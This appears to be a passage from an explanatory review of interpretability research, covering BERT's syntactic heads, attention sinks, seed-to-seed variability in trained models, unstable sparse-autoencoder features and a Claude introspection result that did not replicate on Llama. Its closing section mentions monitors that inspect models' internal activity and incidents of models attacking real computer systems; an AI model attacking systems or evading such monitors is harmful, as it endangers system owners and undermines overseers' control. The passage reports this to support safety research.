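All of these studies looked at finished models. Naomi Saphra argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that this invites just-so stories, in which a researcher finds a neat pattern and assumes that the model uses it. Like a human tailbone, the pattern may be left over from an earlier stage of training, or it may be a side effect that never had a use. Disabling a head doesn't fully settle whether the model uses it, because the rest of the network then receives inputs unlike any in its training, and that alone could lower performance. Saphra proposed repeating an analysis on checkpoints from throughout training. She acknowledged that some simple claims don't need this, and that causal claims also need experiments.

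Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a team that included Saphra, put syntactic heads to this kind of test. They pre-trained BERT-base models from scratch, with three random seeds for each condition, and added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = fill-in-the-blank loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ penalizes attention to a word's grammatical partners, a negative λ rewards it, and setting λ to zero gives ordinary training.

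In ordinary training, syntactic attention appeared suddenly, during a steep drop in the loss between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the models got much better at BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. After 100,000 steps, ordinary models were right on 74% of the pairs, while models with suppressed syntactic attention were right on 67%. The latter were also worse at filling in blanks and at GLUE.

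This is much better evidence than a picture of a head after training, and it suggests that the popular account of syntactic heads was broadly right. But the researchers call syntactic attention "necessary" for grammatical ability, which is too strong. Guessing would give 50%, so the suppressed models had learned a fair amount of grammar some other way. Ordinary models with more syntactic attention weren't better at grammar. Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training left the BLiMP score at 74% and made the models clearly worse at everything else. The penalty may also do more than remove syntax, since a word's grammatical partners are often the most useful clues for predicting it.

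The researchers also suppressed syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps in some models. At 100,000 steps, these models were slightly better at filling in blanks than ordinary ones, with a loss of 1.75 against 1.77, though the advantage faded with longer training. No analysis of a finished model would have shown this effect. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention competes early on with another useful strategy.

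### Attention that does nothing

Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention went to SEP. SEP usually appeared twice in their passages of up to 128 word pieces, so each SEP would have received about 1/128 of the attention if it were spread evenly. More than 90% of the attention from SEP went to itself or to the other SEP, which is evidence against the idea that SEP collects information about the whole passage for other heads to read. If it did, its attention should range over the passage.

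Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to the separator token, SEP, as a "no-op" when its function doesn't apply. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so it can't simply switch off. The head that links objects to their verbs fits this idea, because in that head words that aren't nouns mostly attended to SEP. They also found that, from layer 5 onwards, slightly changing the attention to SEP would change BERT's output very little. Kobayashi and colleagues later found the mechanism: SEP's vectors are short, so a head can put nearly all its weight there and add almost nothing to its output.

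Researchers have since found a similar pattern, called an "attention sink", in current language models. The sink is usually the first position in the text. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Xiao and colleagues named it while trying to process long texts efficiently by keeping only the most recent part in memory. This worked until the first few word pieces were dropped from memory, when the model's predictions became much worse. Keeping just four of those word pieces fixed the problem.

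The usual explanation is close to Clark's. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes to Xiao and colleagues the view that attention has to go somewhere even when nothing matches, and that the early positions serve as a dumping ground. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes the sink as an approximate no-op for some heads and reports that the sink position consistently has the smallest norm, or vector length, which echoes the result for SEP. If this is right, a head that could switch off wouldn't need a sink. One proposal, which *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Miller (2023), adds a constant c when the head converts its scores s into weights:

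weight of position j = exp(sⱼ) / (c + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

When all the scores are very low, c dominates and every weight is close to zero. Other designs put a gate on the head's output.

Removing the first position can badly damage a model that has learned to use it, but this is compatible with the no-op explanation, because the spare attention then lands on real words and adds noise. Work cited in *BOS Summary* (2026) challenges that explanation more seriously, arguing that the sink holds structured information about the whole input and influences what the model writes. Clark and colleagues rejected essentially the same idea for BERT, but it may still be true of some newer models.

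Masked diffusion language models are BERT's nearest modern relatives in this respect. They also process text in both directions, and they generate it by filling in masked words over several rounds. They have attention sinks too, but the sinks' positions shift between rounds. "Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models" reports that blocking the main sinks in these models causes only minor drops in performance.

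## Do findings about one trained model carry over to others?

Some findings carry over. When researchers train the same kind of model several times, similar mechanisms often appear, and at similar points in training. The models differ more in how they handle unusual inputs and where each mechanism sits in the network, even when they get nearly the same test score.

A finding about BERT can be a claim about one checkpoint or about a training procedure. "In the BERT-base that Google released, a head in layer 8 links objects to their verbs" is about a checkpoint, and anyone can check it by downloading the weights. "Training a model the way Google trained BERT produces a head that links objects to their verbs" is about a procedure, and it covers every model that the same architecture, data, objective and settings could produce. Testing the released model on ten thousand more sentences would strengthen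 the first claim but add very little support for the second, because the sample would still contain only one model.

### Same score, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Every copy started from the same pre-trained weights. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

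On new examples from the same source as the training data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a test set designed to detect reliance on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. A model using this shortcut will conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples with the subject and object swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would have given 50%.

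All the copies did badly when the swapped sentence was a passive, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor", with none scoring above 4%. So it's fairly safe to say that fine-tuning BERT on this dataset produces models that take shortcuts, though the copies differ in how badly they confuse subjects with objects. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the copies would have differed even more if each had also been pre-trained separately.

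### Retraining BERT 25 times

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) made it possible to check whether findings about one trained BERT model carry over to others. The team at Google, which included all three researchers who wrote the original pipeline paper, released 25 versions of BERT-base, each pre-trained from scratch with different starting weights and a different data order.

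On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. But it beat all of them on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, and did worse than all of them on SQuAD, a question-answering test. These differences may not all be due to chance, because the original's exact training text was unavailable and the team changed some settings. The checkpoint behind so many BERTology findings may therefore not be typical of any procedure that researchers can now rerun.

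Sellam and colleagues also proposed a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for drawing conclusions about a procedure from a limited number of checkpoints. An average score is uncertain for two reasons: other seeds would have produced other models, and other test items would have produced other scores. The method accounts for both:

1. Score every checkpoint on every test item and average all the scores. Call this average θ̂.
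2. Draw 25 checkpoints at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw test items in the same way, as many as the test contains.
4. Average the scores of the drawn checkpoints on the drawn items. Call this average θ̂*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000. The spread of θ̂* around θ̂ estimates how far θ̂ is likely to be from the true average over all possible seeds and items.

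Suppose there are three checkpoints and four questions. Checkpoint A gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right, B gets 1 and 2 right, and C gets all four right, so θ̂ = (0.75 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.75. One random draw might pick checkpoints A, C and C and questions 1, 3, 3 and 4. On those questions A scores 0.75 and C scores 1, so θ̂* = (0.75 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.92. With so few models and questions, the average varies a lot from draw to draw.

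To test whether a change improves the models, researchers can apply it to each checkpoint and use the same draws for the changed and unchanged versions. The p-value is then the share of draws in which the change made the models worse.

Sellam and colleagues tried the method on gender bias in coreference systems built on BERT, such as a tendency to link "she" to a nurse but not to a doctor. For 60 occupations, they measured the correlation between a system's treatment of male and female pronouns and the real share of men and women in each job. A correlation of 0 would mean no such bias. The correlation averaged 0.42 but ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across checkpoints, even though accuracy was always close to 63%. A researcher with only one checkpoint could have reported that BERT had very little gender bias or a great deal, and either report could have been accurate for that checkpoint.

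The team then trained each model a little further on text in which software had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). Training new models from scratch on the altered text lowered the correlation by another 0.064, but this extra reduction wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.132). It would have appeared significant (p = 0.005) if the team had resampled only the checkpoints and treated the 60 occupations as fixed.

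These experiments measured behaviour. The evidence on BERT's internals is mixed. The heads left after pruning differed between fine-tuning runs, but Chen and colleagues saw syntactic attention emerge in BERT models they trained themselves.

### A narrow field, and whether it mattered

Research on syntax in language models has depended heavily on BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles from before August 2025, which reported 1,015 results. BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT plus its variants for 58%. More than half of the articles used BERT, over twice as many as used GPT-2, the next most popular model. Most of the articles tested only English, and 62% looked at a single type of grammatical phenomenon. The review covers only syntax, so BERT's share of interpretability research as a whole may be smaller.

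Graichen and colleagues wanted to use all these articles to determine what language models know about syntax, but the studies differed too much in their concepts and methods. They instead used 25 papers that had used the same benchmark, BLiMP. This supports the common complaint that BERTology produced many papers but little cumulative knowledge.

Critics also complain that analysis papers don't change what anyone builds. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Insights to Actions* for interpretability and analysis research at the two main conferences on language processing. They built a citation network of about 185,000 papers and surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom worked on other topics.

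The complaint was too strong. Most citations of analysis papers came from outside the subfield. Among respondents who didn't do this kind of research, 60% said it gave them ideas. Only 9 of all 138 respondents said it didn't affect their work. Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 papers from outside the subfield that drew heavily on its ten most-cited papers. Over a third of the 456 proposed new methods.

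But the most influential work outside the subfield seems to have depended much less on analysis research. Of the 50 most-cited papers there, 28 did not draw heavily on any analysis paper. Respondents thought progress would have been slower without analysis research, but not impossible. Those who did such research rated its impact lower than others did. When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a unified, big-picture understanding.

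The study also defined analysis very broadly, including datasets for measuring stereotypes, so some of the influence it found has little to do with looking inside models. A citation shows that people used a finding, but it is no evidence that the finding holds for more than one checkpoint.

### Old debates in a new field

Saphra and Wiegreffe give several examples of mechanistic interpretability reinventing older methods. Like BERT researchers before them, its researchers read attention patterns, tie individual neurons to concepts and train linear probes. They also have the same debates, such as whether correlation is evidence of causation and whether simple features can explain a complex network. Activation patching replaces some of a model's internal values to see how its output changes. One popular guide credited it to a 2022 paper, but two papers had already applied it to neural networks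 in 2020.

Saphra and Wiegreffe blame this partly on the separation between research communities. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic work appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers, and reading lists in popular introductions often started with work from 2021 or 2022. Both had worked in the older field, so they have some stake in the argument, but their examples are specific and easy to check.

They also credit the newer field with bringing energy, money and many new researchers. Its researchers more often back up their interpretations of attention heads with causal tests, and have moved from describing single heads to explaining how heads work together. The best-known example is the induction head.

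Induction heads are one of the best cases of a mechanism that carries over between models. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, probably because copying repeated sequences is so useful for predicting text. Suppose a text mentions "Anna Kowalska" and later says "Anna" again. In a layer before the induction head, a previous-token head has added information about "Anna" to the position of "Kowalska". At the second "Anna", the induction head uses that information to locate "Kowalska" and raises its probability as the next word.

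### What does it mean for two models to share a mechanism?

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that "the same mechanism" can mean several things. Head 3 in layer 5 of one model has no particular reason to match head 3 in layer 5 of another, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. He proposes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

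| Correspondence | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job in both |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It sits in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | It occupies a similar region or shape in the space of weights or vectors |

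Only the functional match is essential, in his view. Induction heads do well on the first four.

Trott tested two of the five on previous-token heads in Pythia, a family of open models that predict the next word. He used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each, and examined them at 16 points in training. For each head, he measured the average attention from each word piece to the one before it:

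score = (A₂,₁ + A₃,₂ + … + Aₙ,ₙ₋₁) / (n − 1)

Here A₃,₂ is the attention weight from the third word piece to the second, and n is the number of word pieces in the sentence. A score of 1 would mean the head attends only to the previous piece.

Strong previous-token attention emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion word pieces, in all four model sizes. The curves for different seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for different sizes 0.95. Larger models developed previous-token heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

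The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and there was little agreement between model sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar result for heads that help Pythia-14M handle ambiguous words. The ability developed at a similar pace across seeds, but the layer with the key heads varied. Similarly, the pipeline claim's rough order reappeared in other models, but the exact layers did not.

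Trott's experiment is an easy case, as he acknowledges. Previous-token heads are very simple, and all the models shared the same training data. He also identified the heads by their attention patterns without testing what they contribute to predictions, and the disputes over BERT's attention showed that the first may not reveal the second. Still, the experiment shows that when a head develops during training can carry over between models better than its position in the network, which gives some support to Saphra's argument for studying models throughout training.

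### When the tool varies

Two studies can also disagree about a mechanism because their tools gave different results. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a very long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights.

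One study paired the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M, but only 30% in Llama 3 8B, a larger model, where each autoencoder had about 131,000 features. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were still easy to interpret, so any single autoencoder probably misses many interpretable features.

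These experiments kept the language model fixed, so they don't test whether two language models learn the same features, but they do show how hard that would be to test. If two autoencoders trained on one model share only 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between two different models isn't evidence that the models differ. The overlap also depends on the autoencoder's design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found over 90% of features shared, using fewer features and an older training method, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the older method is more stable.

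Searches for circuits have a similar problem, though it seems to affect the details more than the core. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes repeated automated searches in five Pythia models. Of the connections found under all five test conditions, 57% to 82% appeared in all three runs, whereas around 90% of the connections specific to one condition appeared in only one run.

### A result that did not carry over to Llama

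Whether a finding carries over to other models is especially important for claims about advanced abilities. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported evidence that some Claude models can, to a limited degree, detect changes to their own internal state. He added a vector for a concept, such as "love", to the model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. To pass, the model had to coherently report an injected thought and name the concept before its own text could reveal the answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed in about 20% of trials under the best conditions.

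In 2026, an independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, and got no passes in 400 trials. Llama wrote normally but didn't mention the concept when the injected vector was weak, and it named the concept but wrote nonsense when the vector was strong.

This is good evidence that not every sufficiently large chat model will pass the test, but much weaker evidence about why Claude did. The researcher suspected Anthropic's training, but the Llama test also used a compressed model, different software and only two concepts. The trials were spread over many settings, with 20 for each combination of concept, strength and prompt. If Llama had passed 5% of the time at just one of those settings, the chance of seeing no passes there would still have been about one in three. A finer search around the most promising strengths also found no passes.

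Part of the ability may still be more general. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models can sometimes detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it.

### The case for studying one model

Research on a single model is still reasonable. Sellam and colleagues needed about 1,700 chip-hours to pre-train each BERT-base, a tiny model by current standards, and nobody is going to train 25 copies of a frontier model for interpretability research. Most models are available from only one training seed, so researchers would study very little if they had to wait for a second.

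A shared model also makes it easier to catch mistakes. Niu and colleagues could challenge the pipeline claim by re-examining the published charts, and Kobayashi and colleagues could explain why BERT's heads attend so much to SEP, because everyone had access to the same models. If each group had trained its own BERT, any disagreement might have come from differences between the models. Sellam and colleagues released a standard set of 25 BERT models to keep this benefit.

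One model is also enough for some general conclusions. A single counterexample can refute a claim about all language models, and a mechanism found in one model gives researchers something specific to look for in others. This approach worked very well for induction heads.

The strongest reason to study a single model is that people sometimes need to know about that particular checkpoint. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards immediate safety work. Newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. It also investigates specific incidents, such as models attacking real computer systems, to find out what led that model to act as it did. A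 finding about Claude is useful for this work even if it doesn't hold for any other model.

Such findings can go out of date quickly, though. Each round of fine-tuning produces a new checkpoint, and McCoy's 100 copies show that similar test scores don't guarantee similar behaviour, so a developer would have to recheck a monitor after every significant update. In a 2020 passage that Trott quotes, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that if mechanisms mostly turned out not to be universal, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Automated tools could reduce the work of studying each new version from scratch, but only if they produce the same result when run twice.
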